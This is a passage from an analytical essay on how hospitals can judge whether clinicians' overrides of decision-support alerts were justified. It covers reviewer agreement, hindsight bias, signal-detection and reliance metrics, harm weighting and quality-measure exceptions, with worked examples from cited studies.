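Other studies report much better agreement. In their 2020 review, Poly and colleagues give kappas of 0.79 to 0.97 for whether overrides were appropriate. Many of these reviewers applied detailed criteria set in advance. In one such study, *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), a clinical pharmacist and a research assistant who hoped to go into medicine agreed on 94% of cases from 2016, with a kappa of 0.87. Because their training was so different, they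 probably agreed mainly because they used the same written criteria. This makes the verdicts consistent between reviewers, but they could still be wrong if the criteria are flawed.

The Vanderbilt specialists also used written instructions, which they first tested on several small batches of cases, but these left more to judgment. Many of the drugs have no agreed dosing standard when kidney function is changing quickly, and some reviewers were more willing than others to wait for another blood test. Stricter instructions would have raised the kappa without showing which reviewers were right.

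### Who sets the standard

Poly and colleagues found that the share of overrides reviewers judged justified ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies with data from 2000 to 2017. The low figure matches a 2014 study of outpatient kidney alerts, *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, in which reviewers approved 85 of 289 overrides. In primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, published in 2013, reports that 158 of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts were inappropriate, so about two thirds were not.

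Nanji and colleagues reported in 2018 that doctors at a 793-bed teaching hospital overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts over three years, and that about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. Wong and colleagues studied 2,448 overrides from July 2016 to April 2017 in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and found that 81.6% were appropriate.

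This variation comes partly from real differences between alerts and partly from how strict the reviewers were. The 2018 study of "inaccurate warning" overrides covered intensive care units with the same mix of specialties as Wong's study, over an overlapping period. Its reviewers judged all 15 of the drug-interaction overrides they examined from 2016 unjustified. In Wong's larger sample, at least 75% of the interaction overrides from 2016–17 must have been judged appropriate for the overall figure to reach 81.6%.

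The 15 cases were unusual because the doctors had called the warnings inaccurate. But the reviewers also considered an override inappropriate if the interaction could harm the patient, however rarely. Hardly any override of a genuine interaction alert could meet that standard, even when the doctor accepts a very small risk because the patient needs both drugs.

The same problem arises when the people who build an alert also write the criteria for judging it. If an alert fires whenever a dose exceeds the limit in a hospital's kidney dosing table, and reviewers use that table to judge the dose, they will find nearly every alert relevant and nearly every override wrong, even if the table is out of date. The reviewers can detect alerts that fired on wrong data, but they can't show that the rule itself is bad. The criteria in the 2018 study included the hospital's own kidney dosing guidelines,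 though reviewers also considered published literature for some alerts.

Reviewers' own specialties can have a similar effect. McCoy suggested that kidney specialists might see every kidney alert as important while surgeons saw the same alerts as noise, and that an intern might value an alert that an experienced doctor didn't need. This may partly explain why reviewers considered 80% of the alerts relevant at Vanderbilt in 2007–08 but only 7% in Seoul in 2019–20. How the researchers chose the alerts probably matters more, since Park and colleagues picked frequently overridden ones because they expected them to be less relevant.

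A hospital can reduce these biases by asking clinicians from outside the alert's design team to write the criteria before anyone looks at the cases. The group should include people who receive the alert, since they know when the standard advice doesn't fit.

### Checking verdicts against harm

If reviewers can tell appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones, patients should do worse after the inappropriate ones. Wong and colleagues tested this by having two pharmacists judge overrides against fixed criteria and having other reviewers, who didn't know those judgments, look for drug-related harm. In 2016–17, possible or definite harm followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of harm were about six times as high after an inappropriate override (odds ratio 6.14; 95% confidence interval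 4.63 to 7.71).

This is the best evidence described here that reviewers' verdicts are meaningful, and the blinding makes it more convincing. But part of the association may come from how the study defined its terms. Most of the interaction alerts concerned drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heart's electrical cycle. A very long interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The pharmacists considered the patient's pre-treatment QT interval when they judged an override. The harm reviewers then counted a corrected interval above 500 milliseconds as harm, and such intervals accounted for 36 of the 56 cases of possible or definite harm in 2016–17.

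Patients who start with a long interval are more likely to have an override judged inappropriate. They are also more likely to exceed 500 milliseconds later, whether or not they receive the new drug. The researchers did not adjust for the starting interval, so some of the sixfold difference could reflect risk that patients already had.

There were also only 56 cases of harm. Given the published rates, roughly 13 of them must have followed inappropriate overrides and 43 appropriate ones. With so few events in one group, an ordinary calculation gives a confidence interval of very roughly 3 to 13, much wider than the one reported. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though its direction looks solid.

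If those counts are right, about three quarters of the harm in 2016–17 came after overrides that the pharmacists had approved. The pharmacists may still have been right to approve them, because patients in intensive care often need risky drugs and can be harmed even when prescribing those drugs is a sound decision.

### Hindsight and missing information

Reviewers usually know what happened after the override, and this can affect their judgment. Suppose 100 doctors make the same override for similar patients, each with a 5% risk of harm. On average, five patients will be harmed. A reviewer who goes by the outcome will condemn those five overrides and approve the other 95, even though all the doctors had the same information and made the same choice.

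Reviewers may rely on later information even when their instructions are careful. At Vanderbilt, they were supposed to judge each alert as of the moment it first appeared, but they could use creatinine results from within 48 hours of the alert to identify laboratory errors and brief rises. They judged 96 alerts from 2007–08 irrelevant and listed a brief rise as a reason for 31 of them. The doctor could not have known at the time that the rise would be brief. In the 2014 outpatient study, too, most of the overrides that reviewers approved involved a temporary dip or fluctuation in kidney function.

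Information that was not in the record when the alert fired helps reviewers judge whether the software fired for the right patients, but it is unfair to use it to judge whether the doctor made a sensible decision. A hospital that wants to answer both questions should ask the reviewer for two verdicts, the first based only on what was in the record when the alert fired and the second after seeing the rest.

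Hiding information recorded after the alert can be simple. In a later trial at Vanderbilt, McCoy used a short browser script to hide pharmacists' recommendations from staff reviewing charts, so that they wouldn't know which patients had received extra attention. A similar script could hide every note and test result dated after the alert.

Reviewers can also know less than the doctor did. The Vanderbilt records covered orders and laboratory results well, but often omitted why the patient needed a drug or how they had tolerated it before. Reviewers had to guess, and often disagreed as a result. If reviewers assume that a doctor who recorded no reason had none, the doctor's score will depend partly on how much the doctor writes down.

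Interviewing doctors soon after an override would fill some of these gaps. But McCoy points out that doctors may respond faster and more carefully when they know someone is watching, so the interviews could change the behaviour under study.

### The unknown untreated course

Even with perfect records, a reviewer cannot see what would have happened if the doctor had acted differently. If a doctor stops a drug after a kidney alert and the kidneys recover, the alert may have prevented an injury, or the kidneys might have recovered anyway. If a doctor gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert and the patient gets better, it can be impossible to tell whether the patient would have become seriously ill without them.

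Judging an alert by later results can make a successful alert look irrelevant. Suppose a patient's creatinine rises, the Vanderbilt alert fires, the doctor stops the drug within an hour, and the creatinine is back to normal the next day. A reviewer could conclude that the rise was transient and that the alert should not have appeared. The alert would then count as a false alarm because the doctor responded quickly. Some of the 31 brief rises in 2007–08 could have been like this.

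Harm after an override is just as difficult to interpret. The one life-threatening event in Wong's 2016–17 study involved a patient whose corrected QT interval was already 535 milliseconds on admission. A doctor overrode an alert about adding trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, to an HIV drug the patient took at home. The patient was also newly taking quetiapine for agitation. The patient's heart stopped, and they died a few days later. The reviewers classed the event as possibly related to the override, but nobody can know whether the patient would have lived if the doctor had followed the alert.

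Reviewers can avoid part of the problem by judging the risk at the time of the decision and ignoring how the case turned out. They still need to know how large that risk was, which requires data on many similar patients, some who got the drug and some who did not. Randomly showing or hiding an alert can provide such data, but it gives an average effect for a group and can't determine whether a particular override was justified. The right verdict for cases that remain unclear is "undecidable". The Seoul panel gave that verdict for only six of 382 responses in 2019–20, fewer than its level of disagreement would suggest.

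The difficulty also encourages reviewers to look only at overrides, where they can at least see what happened when the doctor didn't act. McCoy, Thomas and colleagues (2015) found in *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness* that most studies had reviewed only overrides. In Seoul, 8 of the 21 alerts that doctors clearly followed in 2019–20 were irrelevant, and a review of overrides alone would have missed them.

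### Reasons that clinicians give

Many alerts prompt the clinician to choose a reason for an override. Reviewers often can't trust these reasons, although it would save a lot of work if they could.

Doctors who override an interaction alert most often say that they will monitor the patient. "Will monitor as recommended" accounted for 43.9% of the primary care overrides in the 2013 study. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that it was also the most common reason at a Saudi hospital in 2020, at 33%. Monitoring can be a good response to an interaction, but it is also an easy reason to choose, because it sounds responsible and the software doesn't check whether the doctor follows through. A reviewer can look for an order for the blood test or heart tracing that monitoring would require.

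Comment boxes may not help reviewers, because doctors can leave them blank. In the 2013 study, doctors chose "other" for 98 of the 496 overrides but typed an explanation for only 18 of them.

The override reason "inaccurate warning" is more informative because clinicians seldom choose it. Only 22 of the 493 people who overrode alerts in the intensive care units in 2016 chose it even once, and it accounted for 1% of overrides, so nobody seemed to be using it as a default. Reviewers considered 61 of the 93 overrides they examined (66%) appropriate, including 40 of 48 for allergy alerts. Some of these allergy alerts were plainly wrong, such as one for amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine, in a patient whose seafood allergy someone had recorded as an iodine allergy.

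The label "inaccurate warning" is a good way to find alerts that need repair, but a poor way to count them, because clinicians apply it to so few. It also doesn't prove that a particular override was justified, since reviewers rejected a third of the overrides in 2016. The researchers didn't interview the doctors, so they may have missed some good reasons for overriding. Doctors also rarely corrected the underlying problem. Staff changed only one of the 48 allergy records during the patient's stay in intensive care, so the next doctor would probably have received the same alert.

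### Automated adjudication

Case review is slow, so researchers have looked for facts in the patient's record that can settle some cases automatically. One is whether the patient has had the drug before. If someone with a recorded penicillin allergy has since taken penicillin without a reaction, a new penicillin allergy alert is probably irrelevant.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* examined all 101,492 drug allergy alerts that prescribers received at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2023. In 70% of cases, the hospital had already given the patient the same drug, and in 52%, it had done so after someone recorded the allergy. The study suggests that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts.

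The lower figure, 52%, is much easier to defend. The other 18 percentage points come from alerts for patients who had received the drug only before the allergy entry. One of those doses could have caused the reaction that led to the entry, which would make the earlier treatment evidence for the alert. Even the 52% depends on the assumption that patients who received a drug tolerated it. The study used dose records and did not check whether patients had reacted. Some patients may have had the drug with precautions, such as a second drug to prevent a rash.

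The study also reports that 56% of the alerts were for patients who later received the drug again. This supports the idea that many of the allergies weren't serious, but doctors couldn't have known about the later doses when they responded to the alerts. A program that judged their decisions would have to ignore those doses.

Automated adjudication can also approve decisions that the doctor barely considered. In Birmingham in 2023, doctors overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when the patient had not. If prior treatment had been an important reason for overriding, the rates should have differed more. The study's discussion raises the possibility that doctors override most interruptive alerts automatically, and their stated reasons fit this explanation. For 42.8% of overrides in 2023, doctors chose "Interaction noted, will take precautions", the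 most common reason, although these were allergy alerts. They said the allergy information was incorrect in only 0.4% of overrides.

A rule of this kind can show that an override was justified, but not that it was wrong. The other 30% of the 2023 alerts were for patients with no record of receiving the drug at the hospital. Some of these patients may have taken it elsewhere, and others may have had only nausea. A human still needs to review these cases, but the rule can help by removing easier cases from the review.

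Programs are better suited to finding out what the doctor did. Vanderbilt's reviewers left this to software, and a program could apply the Seoul panel's 48-hour rule to every cancelled order. A hospital could then correct its log for orders that doctors cancelled and re-entered, even if it couldn't afford to review whether each alert was relevant.

*Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, a 2026 study of whether doctors' responses to alerts vary with the patient's race and sex, counts a response only if the alert led to an action such as placing an order. Every dismissal counts as no response, whether or not it was justified. Researchers can analyse many alerts this way, but if an alert fits one group of patients less well than another, doctors will rightly dismiss it more often for that group, and the results could look like worse care. Reviewing even a small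 random sample of dismissals from each group would help to distinguish justified dismissals from worse care.

In 2015, McCoy and colleagues proposed a compromise in which predictive models help human reviewers, who see the alerts alongside the patient's full history. In an earlier randomized trial at Vanderbilt, which McCoy reported in 2010, a pharmacist checked one group of patients every day while they were still in hospital, using a screen that combined alerts, doctors' responses and test results. Doctors did not change these patients' drugs significantly sooner, and the patients did not have significantly fewer drug-related problems. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit. McCoy estimated that it would have needed 703 patients in each group to detect a difference of the size observed.

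Large language models could extend automated review to free-text notes, where doctors often record reasons that a simple rule can't find. A high rate of agreement with experts wouldn't be enough to show that such a reviewer works. A program that called every alert irrelevant would have agreed with the Seoul panel on 93% of the 2019–20 alerts, but it would have found none of the 28 relevant ones and its kappa would have been zero. A test should therefore report separately how many missed alerts and how many cases of mistaken compliance the model finds.

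The experts should also reach their verdicts before seeing the model's, since automation bias could otherwise lead them to agree with it. The model that reviews the overrides should not be the same one that produced the alerts, which was the case at the Nairobi clinics, because any gap in its medical knowledge would affect both the alerts and the verdicts.

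## Measures that credit justified overrides

Once reviewers have decided how clinicians should have responded to each alert, a hospital can credit justified overrides as well as justified compliance. The simplest such measure is the appropriate response rate, the share of all responses judged appropriate. In the Seoul sample from 2019–20, doctors followed 13 of the 28 relevant alerts and overrode 15. Of the 354 irrelevant alerts, they followed 8 and overrode 340, and the other 6 responses were undecidable. Park and colleagues therefore judged 353 of the 382 responses appropriate, a rate of 92.4%.

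A doctor who overrode all 382 alerts without reading them would have been right about the 354 irrelevant ones and scored 92.7%. This comparison counts the six undecidable responses against the real doctors, who score 93.9% without them, while blanket override scores 92.6%. Either way, the rate hardly distinguishes doctors who consider each alert from doctors who dismiss them all.

A formula explains why. Let p be the share of alerts that clinicians should follow, r the share of those that they do follow, and s the share of all other alerts that they override. Then

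appropriate response rate = p × r + (1 − p) × s

If p is the share of alerts that are relevant, overriding every alert scores 1 − p and following every alert scores p. In Seoul p was 7%, so missing every relevant alert could lower the doctors' score by only 7 points. At Vanderbilt, where reviewers considered 80% of the alerts from 2007–08 relevant, following every alert would have scored about 80%, close to the doctors' actual 83%. That 80% score is approximate because the reviewers sometimes accepted a change of treatment after an irrelevant alert. Doctors can therefore achieve a high appropriate response rate by following every alert when most are relevant, or by overriding every alert when few are.

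This is a problem for Ray and colleagues' proposal to define alert fatigue as a lasting fall in the appropriate response rate. If the Seoul doctors had become so tired of alerts that they overrode every one, their rate would have barely changed, and they would not have met the definition.

A hospital can also raise its appropriate response rate by making its software worse. If the Seoul system had fired another 1,000 obviously wrong alerts and doctors had dismissed them all, the rate would have risen to 97.9% with no benefit to any patient.

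### Separate rates for relevant and irrelevant alerts

A simple improvement is to report r and s separately. In the 2019–20 sample, r was 13/28 (46%) and s was 340/354 (96%), for an average of 71%. Doctors who override every alert, or follow every alert, would score 100% on one rate and 0% on the other, for an average of 50%, so the Seoul doctors did better than either.

The average is useful for this comparison, but a hospital shouldn't publish it by itself. A ward that followed 96% of relevant alerts and overrode 46% of irrelevant ones would also average 71%, though it would miss far fewer patients and overtreat many more.

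An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a score that combines following correct advice with overriding wrong advice can mislead. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The improvement came from participants following correct advice more often. Their rate of overriding wrong advice did not improve and was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

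To calculate both rates, reviewers need to examine followed alerts as well as overrides. The rates depend on how strict the reviewers are. If the Seoul panel had reclassified 5 of the 15 missed alerts as irrelevant, r would have risen from 46% to 57% and s would have stayed at 96%. A department that reviews its own alerts could improve its score this way without anyone noticing. Wong's comparison of verdicts with later harm partly supports such reviews, but it doesn't show that departments with higher rates have healthier patients.

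### How many alerts to review

The finding that the Seoul doctors followed 46% of relevant alerts is based on only 28 alerts, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 30% to 64%. The interval for the 96% is much narrower, at 93% to 98%, because the sample contained many more irrelevant alerts. The average of the two percentages could be anywhere from about 62% to 81%.

These intervals account only for random variation in which cases the reviewers sampled. The true uncertainty is larger because the reviewers disagreed about which alerts were relevant and a small group of doctors wrote all the orders.

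To estimate r to within about 10 percentage points, a hospital needs around 96 relevant alerts. If only 7% of alerts are relevant, reviewers would have to read about 1,300 cases. Scoring individual doctors this way is impractical. The Seoul department has about 35 doctors, and the sample contained an average of less than one relevant alert per doctor.

The sample also doesn't represent the department's alerts as doctors saw them. Park and colleagues reviewed up to 20 cases of each alert, however often it fired. They read 16 of the 275 alerts for the antibiotic cefazolin in 2019–20 but only 20 of the 2,125 for sodium bicarbonate, so a cefazolin alert was about six times as likely to be in the sample. This is called stratified sampling. It is a good way to learn something about rare alerts, but the analyst must give each reviewed case a weight before using the results to describe the whole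 department:

weight = alerts of that kind in the hospital / alerts of that kind reviewed

Suppose alert A fires 9,000 times a year and alert B fires 1,000 times, and reviewers read 100 cases of each. In the A sample, 5 alerts were relevant and doctors followed 1 of them. In the B sample, 40 were relevant and doctors followed 32. Without weights, r is 33/45, or 73%. With weights of 90 for A and 10 for B, the hospital had an estimated 850 relevant alerts, of which doctors followed 410, or 48%. The weighted figure is the right one for the hospital, but it is imprecise because each relevant A alert in the sample represents 90 alerts.

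Weighting can't make up for alerts that the reviewers never sampled. The 20 distinct alerts in the Seoul study accounted for 17,326 of the department's 39,286 alerts in 2019–20, or 44%. The rest included all the drug-interaction alerts, so the review doesn't measure how well doctors handled those.

### Discrimination and the threshold for following

Doctors on a ward may follow few relevant alerts because they can't tell them from irrelevant ones, or because they need a lot of convincing before they act. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* applies it to doctors deciding whether to refer a patient for possible cancer. The doctor forms a stronger or weaker impression that each patient needs a referral, and refers when the impression passes a threshold. With a higher threshold, the doctor makes fewer unnecessary referrals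 but misses more patients who need one, and is no better at telling the two groups apart.

For alerts, let w be the share of irrelevant alerts that clinicians follow. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discrimination (d′) and the threshold (c) are

d′ = z(r) − z(w)

c = −½ × [z(r) + z(w)]

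Suppose one ward follows 84% of relevant alerts and 16% of irrelevant ones, and another follows 50% and 2.3%. Both have a d′ of 2, so their doctors are equally good at telling the alerts apart. The first ward has a c of 0 and the second a c of 1, so the second ward's doctors need stronger evidence before they follow an alert. If 30% of alerts are relevant, the wards' compliance rates are 36% and 17%. A manager who saw only those rates might send the second ward for training in recognizing sepsis, though its doctors already do this as well as the first ward's.

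In the 2019–20 data from Seoul, d′ was about 1.9 and c about 1.0. Whether that threshold was too high depends on the harm of each kind of error. Let F again be the harm of following a wrong alert and O the harm of overriding a right one. The threshold that does the least harm on average is

c = ln[(1 − p)F / (pO)] / d′

With F = 2 and O = 8, the best threshold for the Seoul alerts would have been about 0.6, so the doctors were too reluctant to follow them. If both errors were equally harmful, the best threshold would have been about 1.3, and the doctors would have been slightly too willing to follow them.

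The calculation needs only the four counts from a case review, but it assumes that the impressions from relevant and irrelevant alerts follow normal curves with the same spread, and four counts aren't enough to test that assumption. The estimate for Seoul is also imprecise, because the uncertainty in r alone means that d′ could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.4. Adding obviously wrong alerts would inflate d′, just as it inflates the appropriate response rate. The 1,000 extra alerts in the earlier example would raise d′ from 1.9 to 2.4.

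*The message matters*, a 2024 study of software that marks possible cancers on images, calculated d′ and c for each of its experiments. Participants raised more false alarms when the software indicated a cancer than when it did not, whether the message described the cancer as "present" or "likely". Researchers in such experiments know the right answer for every image, but a hospital has to rely on its reviewers, whose mistakes usually make clinicians' discrimination look worse than it is.

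### Weighting errors by harm

A hospital can also add up the harm directly. If M is the number of missed alerts and C the number of cases of mistaken compliance, then

total harm = M × O + C × F

With F = 2 and O = 8, the Seoul doctors' 15 missed alerts and 8 cases of mistaken compliance from 2019–20 caused 136 units of harm (15 × 8 + 8 × 2). Overriding every alert would have caused 224 units (28 × 8), and following every alert would have caused 708 (354 × 2). The doctors therefore caused 39% less harm than the better of these two blanket policies. On this scale, a clinician who never errs scores 100%, and one who does no better than the better blanket policy scores zero or less.

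The same counts gave the doctors almost no advantage over blanket override on the appropriate response rate, because that rate treats both errors as equally bad. The result therefore depends heavily on how the errors are weighted. The doctors' advantage would disappear if following a wrong alert did more than 1.6 times as much harm as missing a right one. This threshold would be about 0.9 if all six undecidable responses were mistaken compliance. A ratio that high seems unlikely for most of these alerts, but it could be realistic for a drug with severe side effects.

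Anyone who sets the weights after seeing the results can choose weights that favor the result they want. A manager who wants more compliance can raise O, and a department that overrides a lot can argue for a higher F. Clinicians should agree on the weights before the review begins, and the hospital should publish the unweighted counts so that others can try different values. Using a single weight for each type of error also ignores severity, since missing sepsis is worse in a patient close to shock than in a stable one. Reviewers could rate the severity of each error, but they could disagree about those ratings too. Trials that randomly show or hide an alert can help check the weights against actual harm.

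### Judgement before and after the advice

When a clinician follows an alert, the alert may have changed the clinician's decision or only matched a decision already made. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed measures that compare a person's judgement before and after seeing advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch to the right answer when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the advice is wrong, so it directly measures justified overrides.

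When a drug alert fires as the doctor places an order, the order records the doctor's first judgement. If the alert is relevant, the order was wrong and following the alert corrects it. Relative AI reliance then equals r, and relative self-reliance equals s. To get a first judgement for a sepsis alert, someone would have to ask the doctor for an opinion before the alert appeared.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in 46 physicians who treat skin disease. Each answered 16 written questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an assistant based on a large language model that cites its sources, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% (110 of 171 decisions), and relative self-reliance was 64.6% (31 of 48).

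The physicians also rated whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, compared with 23 of 25 if they thought none did. The numbers are small, and a physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the sources. Even so, readers could not easily tell from the overall rise in accuracy that physicians often gave up a correct answer when they thought a source supported the wrong one.

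Both rates ignore cases where the first judgement and the advice agree because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, these can't show whether the person relied on the advice. But people sometimes change a correct answer to a wrong one in these cases too. In the CORA study, physicians made 23 such changes overall, and by subtraction, six came after CORA had given the same correct answer. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study of ear images published in October 2026, reports 46 changes from a correct to an incorrect diagnosis, including 33 where the clinician's first diagnosis had matched the AI's. A hospital that reported only the two reliance rates would miss most of these errors.

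Overriding can also be a bad sign. Most overrides in the ear study were mistakes, whereas nearly all of those in Seoul were justified. Clinicians in the ear study initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments, then accepted its recommendation in 79.2% of those cases. Their final diagnosis was right 95.9% of the time when they accepted it, compared with 31.7% when they rejected it. Junior residents were right in only 8 of the 48 cases where they rejected it.

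Results from clinicians have varied. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured both reliance rates in 223 dermatologists classifying images of skin lesions. According to *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, an October 2026 pilot study, those dermatologists followed correct advice more than incorrect advice but mostly relied on themselves. The pilot's participants, mainly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported less trust in them, so asking staff how much they trust an alert is a poor substitute for recording what they do.

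Most earlier studies resemble ward conditions even less. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited lay people or online workers, and 7 used simulated AI. The clinical experiments used written cases or stored images, and participants did not have to look after other patients at the same time. In live use, asking for a first opinion before every alert would slow urgent care, so a hospital could ask for one on a small random sample of alerts. Clinicians could game the rates by entering a careless first answer and then "correcting" it, which would look like good use of the advice.

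### Comparison with the best achievable decision

Judging each response as right or wrong can be unfair when nobody could have known the answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of case. They look at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and measure how much of the possible gain people achieve by combining the two judgments.

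Suppose an alert flags 100 patients for sepsis, but doctors think none of them has it. The alert is right for 80% of the 50 patients with a high lactate and 20% of the other 50. Each correct decision earns one point.

| Strategy | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the alert, or always override it | 50 |
| Follow it only when lactate is high (the ideal) | 80 |
| Actual doctors, who follow 40 alerts with high lactate and 20 without | 62 |
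| Ideal choice of which 60 alerts to follow | 74 |

The possible gain is 30 points, and the doctors achieve 12. Guo and colleagues divide the remaining 18 into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the wrong number of alerts. The ideal decision-maker follows 50 and the doctors follow 60, which loses at least 6 points (80 − 74), or 20% of the possible gain. Discrimination loss comes from choosing the wrong alerts to follow, and is 12 points (74 − 62), or 40% of the possible gain. Telling these doctors to trust the alert less would recover at most 6 points, while showing the lactate more clearly could recover more.

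This division is similar to the one between c and d′, but it doesn't require normal distributions, and the points can include the harm of each error. It also credits doctors for using the available information well. A doctor who overrides an alert in a patient with normal lactate has made the best choice, even though one in five such patients has sepsis.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school entrance test with help from an AI. They confirmed the original finding that people followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it. Their other two examples were spotting fake hotel reviews and predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. None of the three involved clinicians, so the framework still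 needs a clinical test.

Such a test would need the doctor's first judgement, the alert, the final decision, the right answer and the information the doctor had. The last item is hard to handle because no two medical records are identical. If there is only one patient of each kind, the best response an analyst finds will be the one that turned out to be right, and real doctors will look worse than they were. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a cautious estimate by grouping similar cases, and check the estimate on data they had set aside. The doctors' score still depends on how the cases are grouped, and someone could choose a grouping that makes a department look better or worse.

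### Quality measures with reviewed exceptions

Quality programs have long had to deal with patients for whom standard care is wrong, such as someone with a heart attack who is allergic to aspirin. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care*, from Japan, warns that removing these patients from the calculation gives clinicians no credit for recognizing them. Suppose 7 of 10 patients get a recommended drug, one has a good reason not to, and two should have received it but didn't. The score is 7/10 (70%) if the exception counts as a failure, 7/9 (78%) if it is removed, and 8/10 (80%) if it counts as a success.

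American measures distinguish exclusions from exceptions. According to *The American Society of Breast Surgeons and Quality Payment Programs*, an excluded patient never counts, while a patient with an exception counts only if the clinician met the measure. A doctor who withholds a drug because of an allergy therefore gets no credit, but one who gives it anyway would. If a hospital applied this rule to alerts, it would leave out justified overrides and count mistaken compliance as a success. Counting a reviewed exception as a success, and treatment despite a valid exception as an error, would avoid both problems.

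Clinicians' exceptions are often sound when clinicians have nothing to gain or lose by them. Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010) summarizes a study by Persell and colleagues, in which doctors used decision support software to record exceptions to 16 measures and peers reviewed the exceptions. Over seven months, doctors entered 650 exceptions, 36 of them without any medical reason. The reviewers judged 93.6% of the other 614 appropriate and 3.1% inappropriate, and were unsure about the rest.

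Reviewing the exceptions took a lot of work for little change in care. After feedback, doctors changed their management in 8 of the 19 inappropriate cases. Each review took less than five minutes, but each change required 65 reviews, or up to about five and a half hours. Diabetes and coronary heart disease accounted for 17 of the 19 inappropriate exceptions in this 2010 study but only about 200 of the 614 reviews. A hospital could therefore work more efficiently by reviewing exceptions for these two conditions more often and taking a small random sample of the rest.

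Persell and colleagues cautioned that their results might not hold where payment depends on the score, since a doctor could then record an exception to hide a failure. Britain's payment scheme for family doctors, the Quality and Outcomes Framework, lets practices report exceptions. *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework*, a 2011 review, quotes a study that found generally low rates and little evidence of widespread gaming. In that study, patients' characteristics explained only 2.7% of the variation in exception reporting. The review doesn't report what explained the rest, which could include differences in patients' illnesses as well as practices' habits. A low rate alone therefore doesn't show that the exceptions were valid.

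Independent review makes gaming harder but can be unfair in other ways. Since 2021, Israeli hospitals have been able to ask the health ministry to remove individual cases from their quality scores. Awawdi, Maoz and colleagues interviewed ten hospital quality managers in 2024 for *From exception to insight* (2026). Only one knew the official guidelines well, and three believed there were none. Experienced managers said they had learned to submit more appeals and win more of them. One thought she had missed valid cases early on because nobody had trained her. A hospital's score may therefore depend partly on its quality manager's experience.

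The override reasons recorded in alert software could serve as a first draft of an exception report. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors commented in 2021–22, for example, that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug or that another physician was responsible. The first is a plausible medical exception if the patient's record supports it. The second may also be reasonable, but only if the other physician dealt with the problem.

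### Evaluation separate from agreement

Software can record whether a clinician evaluated an alert separately from whether they agreed with it, as TREWS does. If nobody follows an alert without evaluating it, then

compliance rate = share evaluated × share of evaluated alerts followed

One ward might evaluate 90% of its alerts and follow 40% of those, while another evaluates 45% and follows 80%. Both have a compliance rate of 36%, but the first should check whether its alerts are accurate, and the second should find out why more than half of its alerts go unanswered. A target for the share of alerts evaluated would not encourage either ward to follow bad advice.

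*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites research that found intensive care clinicians ignored, relied on, considered or negotiated with AI recommendations for sepsis. An evaluation rate can help separate ignoring from the other three responses, but not relying from considering, because a clinician who accepts the advice without thinking may click the same button as one who accepts it after examining the patient.

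This measure takes the least work because it needs no case review, but it is also the easiest to game. Clinicians can dismiss every alert within seconds, and a hospital can score 100% by making the alert impossible to close without an answer. The blood pressure alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* was a hard stop of this kind. Doctors answered "remind me next visit" 182 times in 2021–22, and clicked it more than once in 18 of those cases. Counting these answers as evaluations would credit doctors for putting off the decision, so they need their own category.

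The TREWS and SCREEN results are only limited evidence that evaluating alerts helps patients. The evaluation rate is still a reasonable check that alerts reach someone, provided reviewers also read a sample of the dismissals.

### A set of measures for one sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital's sepsis alert fires 2,700 times in a year. The software records whether a doctor evaluates each alert within 30 minutes. An analyst counts an alert as followed if the patient gets a new antibiotic order within three hours, and overridden otherwise. Doctors evaluate 2,430 alerts on time (90%) and follow 900, for a compliance rate of 33%.

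Reviewers from outside the alert's design team then judge a random sample of 150 followed and 150 overridden alerts, using only what was in the record at the time.

| | Alerts in the year | Reviewed | Weight | Right response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 900 | 150 | 6 | 100 | 50 |
| Overridden | 1,800 | 150 | 12 | 135 | 15 |

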